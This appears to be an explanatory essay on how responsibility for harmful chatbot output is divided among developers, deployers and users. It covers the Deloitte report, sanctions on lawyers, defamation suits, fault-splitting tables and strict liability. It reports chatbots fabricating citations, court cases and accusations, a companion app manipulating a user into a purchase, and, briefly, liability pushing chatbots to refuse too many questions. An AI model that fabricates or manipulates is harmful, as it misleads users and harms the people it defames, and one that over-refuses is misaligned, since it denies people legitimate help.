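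Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The client had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. These tasks probably seemed clerical, but completing a citation requires the sort of obscure fact that language models tend to invent.

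According to the letter, staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte confirmed the false citations only after a newspaper asked about four of them. In October its chief executive apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)).

The firm repaid A$97,587, about 22 per cent of the contract's value, according to a press release from the Australian Greens, who thought the refund far too small (*Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, 2025). The department maintained that the substance of the review was sound, so a partial refund may have been reasonable. But clients pay for such a report partly to avoid checking the work themselves, and a few invented references give them reason to check all of it.

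The problem also occurred outside Australia. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province in which Deloitte cited fake studies under the names of real researchers.

### When the developer hid the fault

A deployer is unlikely to defeat a customer's claim by arguing that the developer concealed a fault or exaggerated the model's reliability. Aesthetify had to answer for its chatbot although another firm had built it, and the British guidance takes the same position. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". They can still present evidence about foreseeability or the comparative fault of others, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*.

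A developer's concealment can still reduce the deployer's blame if reasonable testing would not have exposed the fault. Suppose a developer tells an airline that its model gets one policy question in 1,000 wrong, when the developer's own tests found one in 20. A test with 300 questions would produce about 15 errors, so the airline could have discovered the truth through the testing it already owed its customers. If the developer hid a fault that appears once in 5,000 conversations, the same test would have a 94 per cent chance of missing it, and the airline would have a much better excuse. The airline would also have a good excuse if the developer changed the model after the test without saying so.

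The contract between the developer and the deployer largely determines who finally pays for harm. The developer may give a warranty, such as a promise that the model will reach a certain accuracy on agreed tests, and the deployer can claim compensation if it doesn't. An indemnity obliges one company to reimburse the other for claims by customers. But software suppliers commonly sell their products "as is", without such promises, and cap the compensation they will pay.

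Suppose the airline pays 500 customers $650 each because of a fault that the developer has agreed to cover. If the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, $60,000, the airline bears the remaining $265,000. The customers can still claim from the airline because they never signed that contract. Courts may refuse to enforce the cap if the developer lied about its product.

A developer whose liability is capped at a low amount has little reason to look for faults, and an airline with a full indemnity has little reason to test the model. It would make more sense for each to pay for the harms it can prevent more cheaply than the other. The developer could cover unannounced changes to the model, and the airline could cover errors from outdated fare rules. A small clinic may have to accept whatever terms the supplier offers, and an indemnity from a small supplier is worth little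 if the supplier can't pay.

Clients also use contracts to control how their consultants use AI. Templates from Australia's Department of Finance let agencies forbid AI or require consultants to use only approved systems, check the output and keep detailed records. The government planned another clause making consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI, according to the Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. In Canada, Newfoundland and Labrador now requires bidders to declare whether they plan to use AI, and can audit how they use it (CFJC Today's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026)).

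A clause requiring quality checks might not have prevented Deloitte's errors, because the firm already trained its staff to compare AI output with the original sources. Detailed records would at least help a client find out whether the staff had done so.

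## What users answer for

The tribunal thought Moffatt did not have to check one page of Air Canada's website against another, but it seems reasonable to expect users to check some answers. The user is often the only person who knows what an answer is for. A developer usually can't tell whether a question about a medicine dose comes from a novelist or from someone about to use it. The user is also the last person who can stop a false answer before it does harm.

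Users also partly shape the answers they get. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, imagine someone who asks a model to "demonstrate" that a medical treatment works and then presents the result as an objective summary of the evidence. They hold this user responsible for asking a slanted question and not checking the answer, even if the model invented the references. They also hold the developer responsible, along with any institution that let the text through, and say that sharing responsibility does not dilute it.

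But a user who checked everything would get little benefit from a chatbot, so a duty to check needs some limit.

### When checking is worth the trouble

A simple rule is to check an answer when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of checking. The American judge Learned Hand made much the same comparison in 1947 to decide whether a barge owner had been careless. The table applies the rule to three answers.

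| Answer | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Cost of checking | Check if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare rule | 1% | $650 | $6.50 | $5 | 0.8% |
| Citations in a court filing | 17% | $3,000 | $510 | $150 | 5% |
| Medicine dose | 0.1% | $500,000 | $500 | $10 | 0.002% |

Most of these figures are illustrative. The 17 per cent is the lower end of the range that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives for specialist legal research tools, based on a 2025 article. The $3,000 comes from Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. It is the median amount that US courts ordered lawyers to pay over hallucinated material, counting only cases where they ordered a payment.

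Whether to check the fare rule is a close decision. A customer who thinks the airline's chatbot gets one answer in 200 wrong has an expected loss of $3.25 and can sensibly skip the check. The dose is worth checking with a pharmacist even if the chatbot gets only one dose in 50,000 wrong. Newer legal tools may well have error rates below 17 per cent, but the $3,000 covers only the lawyer's own loss. His client may lose the case, and his opponents have to pay somebody to search for decisions that don't exist. The rule has to include other people's losses if it is to cover what a user owes them.

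### Where the rule breaks down

Users usually have some idea of what is at stake and how long a check would take, but they rarely know the chance of error. They learn even less about it from their own checks than a deployer would from tests, since 20 answers without a mistake rule out only error rates above about 14 per cent. To show in this way that a chatbot gets fewer than one dose in 50,000 wrong, a user would have to check about 150,000 doses without finding a mistake. When the stakes are high and checking is quick, it is better to check without trying to estimate the chance of error.

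The user with the delusion has a worse problem, because the belief that needs checking also distorts his estimate of how likely the chatbot is to be wrong. If he thinks there is one chance in a million that it is wrong to agree with him, a possible loss of $500,000 becomes an expected loss of only 50 cents, and under the rule checking is not worth the effort.

The rule also assumes that a check would find the error. A pharmacist would catch nearly every dangerous dose, but a patient searching the web might catch only a third of them, making her check about a third as valuable. Asking the chatbot to confirm its own answer may be worth nothing. Brown and Hummel (2024) report in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* that when a journalist asked ChatGPT for the text of a lawsuit it had described wrongly, it invented an entire complaint.

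The people who most need an answer are therefore often the least able to check it. Germani and Spitale conclude that where users lack knowledge, more of the burden falls on the system's design, which should make its sources easy to inspect. This would probably help more than reminding users of their duty. If the airline displays its actual rule under the chatbot's answer, checking might take 10 cents' worth of the customer's time instead of $5 worth. Checking would then be worthwhile even if only one answer in 6,000 were wrong.

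### Lawyers who filed invented cases

A lawyer who files invented court decisions has few of these excuses. In the best-known example, two lawyers represented a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury. Their brief cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, the two lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, according to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

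In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel wrote that there was "nothing inherently improper" about lawyers using a reliable AI tool, but that existing rules give them a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file. Ambrogi (2023), in *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases*, reports Castel's view that he might not have needed to punish the lawyers in the case if they had admitted the problem soon after the other side raised it. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, partly through "conscious avoidance" of the truth.

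Damien Charlotin, who maintains the database, had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. There had been 117 so far in the fourth quarter, which would reach about 200 by the end of December at the same pace, though some decisions probably reach the database late. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't think hallucinations in court filings are a major problem. In Britain, a barrister's separate count of suspected and confirmed cases reached 100 in October (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

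These figures count decisions, whether or not anyone was punished. Vaquill AI found 587 US entries involving lawyers in October, and only 116 of them recorded a professional sanction. We also can't use the figures to work out how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many fakes went unnoticed.

Some recent sanctions have been much harsher than the one in *Mata*. On 24 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that when a federal court asked her for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that included none of them. The suspension was also for neglecting other clients. Mach's *‘Out of character’* (2026) reports that a Canadian tribunal suspended a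 lawyer with a clean 30-year record for six months because she had lied about using ChatGPT. In June, a US federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. The court said lesser sanctions might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they tried to correct their filing.

In most of these cases, the lawyers trusted the chatbot too much and then concealed the result. A lawyer who keeps defending a citation after an opponent says the case doesn't exist may be deceiving the court, not just being careless. The harshest penalties are therefore poor evidence of how much blame careless trust deserves by itself.

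Even without the concealment, the lawyers were clearly at fault. They had a professional duty to make sure their filings were accurate, and courts and clients depend on lawyers to do so. They could also have easily checked whether the cited decisions existed, since *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that let anyone do this. Checking whether a real decision supports the argument requires reading it, which takes longer. Other people also bore much of the harm. A judge can end a case over false citations, which can punish a client who did nothing wrong. One New York federal judge did so, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

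Most people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill AI counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves, about 59 per cent of the total. Hicks points out that such people often use AI because they can't get a lawyer. Their mistakes waste as much of their opponents' time as a lawyer's would, and they can use the same free tools if they know about them. But they never promised anyone professional care, and may not realise that a chatbot can invent a case and quotations from it. A warning seems a fair response to a first mistake of this kind.

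### When blaming the user is unjust

Blame usually requires knowledge and control, and some users have too little of either. It would be cruel and mistaken to say that Sewell Setzer, at 14, should have been more sceptical of the characters he talked to. A child can know that a companion is software without understanding what that implies about its declarations of love. Still, being young doesn't excuse everything. A teacher can fairly criticise a 16-year-old who hands in a chatbot's essay without reading it.

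People in crisis may know that chatbots make mistakes and still be unable to apply that knowledge to the answer they are reading. The user with the delusion could check the answer with a friend, but he may already suspect the friend. If he then threatens a neighbour, people can reasonably ask whether he understood that doing so was wrong and could have stopped himself. They would learn little by asking why he hadn't checked the chatbot's answer.

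A competent adult whose trust a company has cultivated is harder to judge. Suppose a companion app tells a woman for months that it cares about her, then recommends a supplement that the company sells, and she buys it without looking it up. A friend might fairly tell her that she should have been more careful, but the company cannot fairly do so, because it designed the app to make her feel that she didn't need to be. So a user can be somewhat at fault even when the company has lost the right to complain about it.

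This argument helps professionals less. In a case decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a research tool from the established legal publisher Westlaw. According to Vaquill AI, the court said the risk of errors remained even with tools from trusted legal technology companies. That seems right, since the lawyer's duty is to his client and the court, and neither had encouraged him to trust the tool.

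Excusing users too readily also has drawbacks. Telling a competent adult that nobody could have expected her to check anything treats her rather like a child and gives her no reason to be careful next time. It seems better to ask what she could reasonably have done at the time, given what she knew and what the company had done to make her less wary.

### Whether a warning shifts responsibility

A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes probably shifts little responsibility to users, because it gives them very little of the knowledge that blame requires. If three answers in 100 are wrong and the notice appears under all of them, a user who checks every answer will find nothing wrong with 97. The experiments on warnings also give little reason to think that general notices protect people. A specific warning, such as "I have no information about fare changes since March", shifts much more responsibility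 because the user knows what to check.

A company can also ask users, in its terms of use, to accept the risk. According to Brown and Hummel, OpenAI warned in its terms that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable" and that users should take care, especially when the stakes were high. Few people read such terms, and a child who clicks "agree" hasn't made a considered decision to accept the risk. If the company advertises the product as reliable but says otherwise in its terms, users can hardly be blamed for believing the advertising.

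A warning can even count against the company, since it shows the company knew about the problem. A wet-floor sign is useful, but it doesn't excuse a shop for leaving the leak for a year. A warning fairly shifts some responsibility to an adult who understands the particular risk and has a practical way to check. The developer should still prevent the errors it can easily prevent.

### Harm to people who never trusted the output

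Two American defamation cases tested warnings where the person harmed was not the user. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. The suit had nothing to do with him. Riehl found this out within 90 minutes, and Walters sued OpenAI.

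A Georgia judge let the case proceed in January 2024 but ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, before any trial, for three independent reasons. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes much of her reasoning:

- **Meaning:** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts" without trying to verify it. Riehl had seen repeated warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information.
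- **Fault:** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that releasing a chatbot known to hallucinate was negligent in itself, but the judge replied that this would amount to strict liability. As a public figure, he also failed to show "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.
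- **Damages:** Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, and he wasn't entitled to any other kind of damages.

The first reason depended on Riehl's knowledge as well as the warnings, so the ruling doesn't establish that a notice is enough when the reader knows less. Riehl was on the foundation's board, which made him unusually well placed to doubt the story. Goldman observes that if warnings were enough to defeat defamation claims, such lawsuits would be pointless. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects the court's assumption about readers to become harder to defend as people trust AI more. Developers would then be less able to rely on warnings as their products improved.

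The second reason might not defeat a better-prepared plaintiff. Walters didn't challenge OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce hallucination "industry-leading". A plaintiff who could show that a cheap check would have prevented most such errors would have a much stronger case for negligence.

The activist Robby Starbuck got further against Google. He alleges that its chatbots gave people false statements that he had a criminal record and had been accused of sexual assault, with made-up sources for these claims. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). As at the same stage of *Garcia*, she did not decide whether the allegations were true. Google had agreed to assume, for this stage only, that a chatbot's output can be defamatory.

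Google argued that its warnings meant no reasonable person would rely on the output. The judge declined to consider this argument without evidence of what the warnings said and which users had seen them. She said *Walters* was different because the court in that case had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. She added that Delaware law doesn't require proof that anybody believed the statement.

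Starbuck had also written to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all 22 of the statements he is suing over. If the letters identified the false claims and the responsible people ignored them, that could be evidence of actual malice. A general warning to users would be a poor answer to such a complaint, because Google would have known about a particular falsehood. Starbuck has weaker evidence of how many people saw false claims about him. He relies on the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and Google fairly pointed out that he was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of constant fabrication. The judge held only that the figure might be true.

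Walters and Starbuck were not harmed by their own trust in a chatbot. A warning to users may protect people like them if it makes readers doubt what they read, but it can't show that the person defamed accepted any risk. Users who repeat a false accusation can also be responsible for the harm. AEI (2025) argues that if a journalist published such an accusation, the victim would have a better chance of winning against the newspaper than against the chatbot's maker, and considers this sound policy. A newspaper has editors who can check the story, and the victim can read it and object.

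Private decisions offer less protection to the people they affect. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the answer contains an invented accusation. Checking would take $30 worth of his time. Wrongly rejecting the applicant would cost him perhaps $500, since there are other candidates, so his expected loss is $10 and he doesn't check. But the job is worth $20,000 to her, so her expected loss is $400. He ought to check for her sake, whatever the notice under the answer says. She never sees that notice, and she may never find out why she didn't get the job.

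## Dividing responsibility among the three

When a chatbot's answer causes harm, the developer, the deployer and the user may each have been able to prevent it. People dividing the responsibility usually ask who knew about the risk, who could have prevented the harm, who could have done so with the least effort or expense, who profited, and who had taken on a role with duties.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should try to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. This is a reason to make whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it.

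These criteria often assign responsibility to different parties. A developer may know that its model confuses daily and weekly doses, but only the clinic using the model can see what the doctor prescribed. A party that makes no profit, such as the charity with a free advice chatbot, can also have duties.

Cost is easy to misjudge from a single case. Suppose checking a dose with a pharmacist takes $10 worth of a patient's time. If a clinic's chatbot answers 100,000 questions about doses a year, checking every answer would cost patients $1 million. The clinic might spend $20,000 on software that compares each answer with the prescription on file. The clinic can therefore avoid such errors most cheaply, even though any one patient could have avoided his own injury for $10.

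Calabresi's criterion can also pick out somebody who did nothing wrong. A developer might be able to fix a fault cheaply once it knows about it, and still be blameless for the first injury. Cost seems more important for deciding who should pay than for deciding whom to blame, where knowledge and duties seem to matter more.

### Why blame and compensation add up differently

Moral blame isn't a fixed sum, so one person's blame needn't shrink when someone else is also at fault. If two night guards both fall asleep and a thief steals goods, neither guard is only half as blameworthy because the other was asleep too.

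Compensation has to add up to the loss. The owner of the goods is owed $100,000 no matter how many guards were asleep. When a court says that one guard was 50 per cent at fault, it is deciding his share of that sum, and the percentage doesn't measure how much criticism he deserves.

### A wrong dose

In a hypothetical case, a doctor prescribes a tablet to be taken once a week. The patient asks the clinic's chatbot how often to take it and gets the answer "once a day". He follows this advice for nine days, although the box is labelled "once a week", and ends up in hospital. His medical bills and lost wages come to $100,000.

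The chatbot runs on a developer's model. The developer warns in its documentation that the model sometimes confuses daily and weekly doses, and advises customers to check its answers against patients' records. The clinic never connected the chatbot to its records. A reasonable division of responsibility might be 50 per cent to the clinic, 30 to the developer and 20 to the patient.

| Criterion | Clinic (50%) | Developer (30%) | Patient (20%) |
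|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The documentation described the fault | It knew about the fault and disclosed it | He had seen a general notice about mistakes |
| Ability to prevent the harm | It could have checked the prescription | It could have blocked answers about doses by default | He could have read the box |
| Cheapest prevention | Yes, since it held the records | No, since it couldn't see the prescription | Only if we ignore all the other patients |
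| Profit | It saved on nurses' time | It earned a fee | None |
| Role | Professional duties to patients | A duty to sell a reasonably safe product | Ordinary care for himself |

The clinic has the largest share of responsibility because it does badly on every criterion. The developer was honest about the fault, but it sold the model to clinics and left the safeguard to them. The patient was holding the answer in his hand and could have read it in seconds, so under the checking rule he clearly should have. But his share is small because he was asking his own clinic. As Germani and Spitale point out, even a well-worded question can only make an accurate answer more likely.

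No formula produces these percentages. Another judge might reasonably choose 60, 25 and 15, and each point is worth $1,000.

### What the patient recovers

What the patient receives depends on the legal rule as well as on the shares. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, explain the main American rules, which give these results here:

| Rule | Clinic pays | Developer pays | Patient bears |
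|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault, each defendant paying its own share | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| The same, but barring claimants who are 50 per cent or more at fault | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Clinic bankrupt, each defendant liable for its own share | $0 | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Clinic bankrupt, joint and several liability | $0 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
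| Strict liability of the developer, with a deduction for the patient's fault | $0 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Strict liability of the developer, without a deduction | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |

Pure comparative fault reduces the patient's compensation by his share of the fault. Many states also bar claimants who bear about half the fault or more, which doesn't affect a patient who was 20 per cent at fault. But if the bar is set at 50 per cent, a patient with $100,000 in damages recovers $51,000 if he was 49 per cent at fault and nothing if he was 50 per cent at fault. A few states keep an older rule, contributory negligence, which bars anyone who was at fault at all.

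Joint and several liability lets the patient collect everything he is owed from either defendant. If the clinic is bankrupt, the developer has to pay the clinic's $50,000 as well as its own $30,000. That seems harsh on a developer with 30 per cent of the fault, but without the rule the patient, with 20 per cent, would bear 70 per cent of the loss. Some states make a defendant pay for the others only if it has most of the fault, in which case this developer would owe just $30,000. Under the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law of 1977, the remaining parties share the unpaid amount in proportion to their fault, so the developer would pay $60,000 and the patient would bear $40,000.

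Some defendants may be unable to pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a policy article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Disney opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million, so the technology may well remain in use after the company that families were suing is gone.

Under strict liability, the patient only has to prove the defect and its link to his injury, but many American courts still reduce his award for his own fault. The table shows only what the patient collects. A developer that pays him can usually try to recover part of the money from the clinic.

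### Changing one fact at a time

Scoring each party's fault separately makes it easier to see how the shares change. Scores of 5 for the clinic, 3 for the developer and 2 for the patient produce the original percentages. The next table changes one fact in each row and assumes pure comparative fault.

| Changed fact | Points: clinic, developer, patient | Shares (%) | Patient recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
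| None | 5, 3, 2 | 50, 30, 20 | $80,000 |
| The developer knew about the fault and hid it | 3, 15, 2 | 15, 75, 10 | $90,000 |
| A nurse ignored an alert about the answer | 20, 3, 2 | 80, 12, 8 | $92,000 |
| The patient ignored an alert beside the answer | 3, 3, 9 | 20, 20, 60 | $40,000 |
| The patient is nine years old | 7, 3, 0 | 70, 30, 0 | $100,000 |

If the developer hid the fault, its score rises steeply. The clinic's score falls, but not to zero, because a clinic should test a chatbot on doses whatever the documentation says. The patient's carelessness is the same as before and no more excusable, but his share halves because the total score is higher.

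Ignoring an alert adds heavily to a party's share of the fault because the alert warned of a particular danger, not just a general risk. Suppose the clinic's software detected that the answer contradicted the prescription, and a nurse dismissed the alert without reading it. The clinic then had the information and the means to stop the harm within minutes. If instead the patient had dismissed a message that read "your prescription is for one tablet a week", most of the fault would be his. He would recover $40,000 under pure comparative fault, and nothing in a state that bars claimants who were mostly at fault.

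A nine-year-old can't reasonably be expected to see the danger. The clinic's score rises because its records showed the child's age. A court might also assign a share to a parent who left the child in charge of the tablets. The developer would find it hard to argue that it never expected children to use chatbots, since a survey cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation found that 86 per cent of 9- to 17-year-olds use or interact with AI. The group wants Congress to require chatbot developers and deployers to take precautions against foreseeable harm to minors and to publish the results of safety tests. Such a law would make it easier to show that a company that took no precautions was at fault.

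### How mock jurors divide fault

In American trials, juries often set these percentages, and some jurors may want to blame the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues gave each of 199 Americans two of four cases, which included a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

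At first, 36 per cent of participants gave the AI system some of the fault. When they had to reassign that share, they gave part of it to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of these cases, depending on how the researchers counted. The range is so wide that it is hard to say how common the problem is, but it could be expensive for victims. Suppose a juror in the dose case first gives the clinic 40 per cent, the developer 20, the patient 10 and the chatbot 30. If she then splits the chatbot's 30 equally among the other three, their shares become 50, 30 and 20. The patient loses $10,000 because the juror first assigned fault to a chatbot, which can't pay.

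Nguyen and colleagues also taught participants the legal rules and showed them how their percentages affected the payments. Participants rarely moved a party's percentage across a threshold such as 50 per cent, and those who did gave reasons that mentioned neither the rule nor the money. The researchers suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect victims from defendants who can't pay, but it wouldn't restore the $10,000, because the court would still deduct the victim's own share.

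Legislators can also decide in advance how courts should divide responsibility. A 2026 Colorado law requires courts to divide it between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in certain discrimination cases, such as those over decisions that an automated system materially influenced.

### What experts and the public think

Experts put most of the responsibility on developers and governments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer a survey over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Each expert rated only risks they knew about.

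For nearly all the risks, the median responsibility rating for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 for most of them. Users got at most a moderate rating, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. Deployers often came in between, and some experts wanted to rate them higher. One pointed out that companies that buy a model can ignore even effective safeguards against overreliance.

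A survey of the American public found a similar emphasis. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, asked 960 people who should address the potential harms of generative AI. Participants answered in their own words and could name several parties:

| Who should address the harms | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Government and regulators | 48.9% |
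| AI companies | 46.7% |
| End users | 11.6% |
| The general public | 7.1% |

In addition, 29.5 per cent described it as a shared effort. Nearly 90 per cent of participants didn't name users, but many of them may not have considered whether users have a duty to check answers. The sample was also unusual, as 93 per cent of participants used generative AI. An earlier American survey that Li and colleagues cite found that people assigned more responsibility to governments and individuals than to companies, so public opinion may depend a lot on how researchers ask.

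Who people blame also depends on what the chatbot did. Shi and colleagues asked their 34 participants who was responsible for each manipulative reply. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it gave a list of dubious academic references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. Six blamed the user for being taken in by flattery. People seem to blame the company when the behaviour looks designed and the model when it looks like a malfunction. But a company is also responsible for how often its product malfunctions, and the model can't compensate anyone. One participant thought that a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area", so disclaimers may reduce blame even when they don't help users avoid mistakes.

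These opinions are useful evidence on some of the criteria. Experts are likely to know who can prevent a particular kind of error, and public expectations help to show whether it was reasonable for a patient to trust his clinic's chatbot. But both surveys were about who should address risks, not who should pay for an injury. Governments ranked high in both, but a patient usually can't make a regulator pay his hospital bill.

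The expert ratings also combine several criteria in one number. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so we can't tell whether a developer's rating of 5 means that it ought to act, that it is able to, or that it causes the problem. They describe the experts' disagreements about responsibility as "largely normative", meaning that more data wouldn't resolve them. The panel may also have attracted people who were already worried about AI. Even a representative panel could only show a judge how people weigh knowledge against profit, not whether that weighting is right.

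### For and against strict liability

The best argument for strict liability is that fault can be very hard to prove. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that AI's complexity can hide the details of a company's mistake, so an injured person may lose in court even when it seems clear that somebody made one. Courts faced a similar problem with manufactured goods in the twentieth century and responded with strict product liability. American law has since drifted back towards negligence for faulty designs and warnings, but liability remains truly strict for manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle.

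When courts decide negligence, they also tend to compare a company with its competitors. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the rule in the English case *Bolam*, under which professionals aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts. If courts applied this rule to developers and few of them tested for confusion between daily and weekly doses, a developer that hadn't done so could argue in its defense that most others hadn't either.

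Sometimes nobody was careless. Under a fault rule, the patient then pays the whole $100,000 himself, which is an example of the responsibility gap. Strict liability moves that cost to a company that can spread it across its customers. It also gives the company a reason to look for safeguards that no court would yet require.

The most serious objection to strict liability is that it could close services that do more good than harm. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a year about drug doses. Its mistakes cause 20 injuries costing $100,000 each, but its correct answers prevent 50 equally costly injuries. The company earns $1 million a year from the service. Under strict liability it would owe $2 million, so it would shut the service down, and patients would suffer 50 injuries instead of 20.

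The company could stay open by charging a little over a dollar more per question. Each answer prevents $5 worth of injuries on average, so the higher price would still be a bargain, but patients may not realise this or may be unable to pay. A health insurer that would otherwise cover the 50 injuries has a good reason to pay for the answers. The objection is therefore strongest for free services and for benefits that are hard to charge for.

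Strict liability could also make chatbots decline too many questions, because a developer would pay for harmful answers but not for harm that a refusal caused. One expert in Saeri and colleagues' study, discussing discrimination by AI systems, similarly argued that if manufacturers were responsible for knife crime, they would end up making blunt knives.

If the developer always pays and can't recover anything from the clinic, the clinic is in the same position as an airline with a full indemnity, and saves nothing by connecting its records.

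Courts can address part of the problem of proof without strict liability. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that strict liability serves victims better when there is really no evidence of what happened between a person and a system. But it argues that missing evidence "is not neutral" if the developer or deployer controlled the logs. If a clinic deleted its chatbot's conversations, a court could infer that they would have supported the victim's case, without making careful clinics pay for every error.

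Strict liability makes most sense for errors that are dangerous and easy to check automatically, such as a dose that contradicts the prescription on file. It is less suitable for open-ended advice, where people disagree about what counts as an error and a refusal may do more harm than an imperfect answer. Calabresi's criterion suggests making the clinic strictly liable for dose errors, since it has the prescription. A small clinic might not be able to pay $100,000, so the law would also have to require insurance. Insurers could then charge less to clinics that connected their records.
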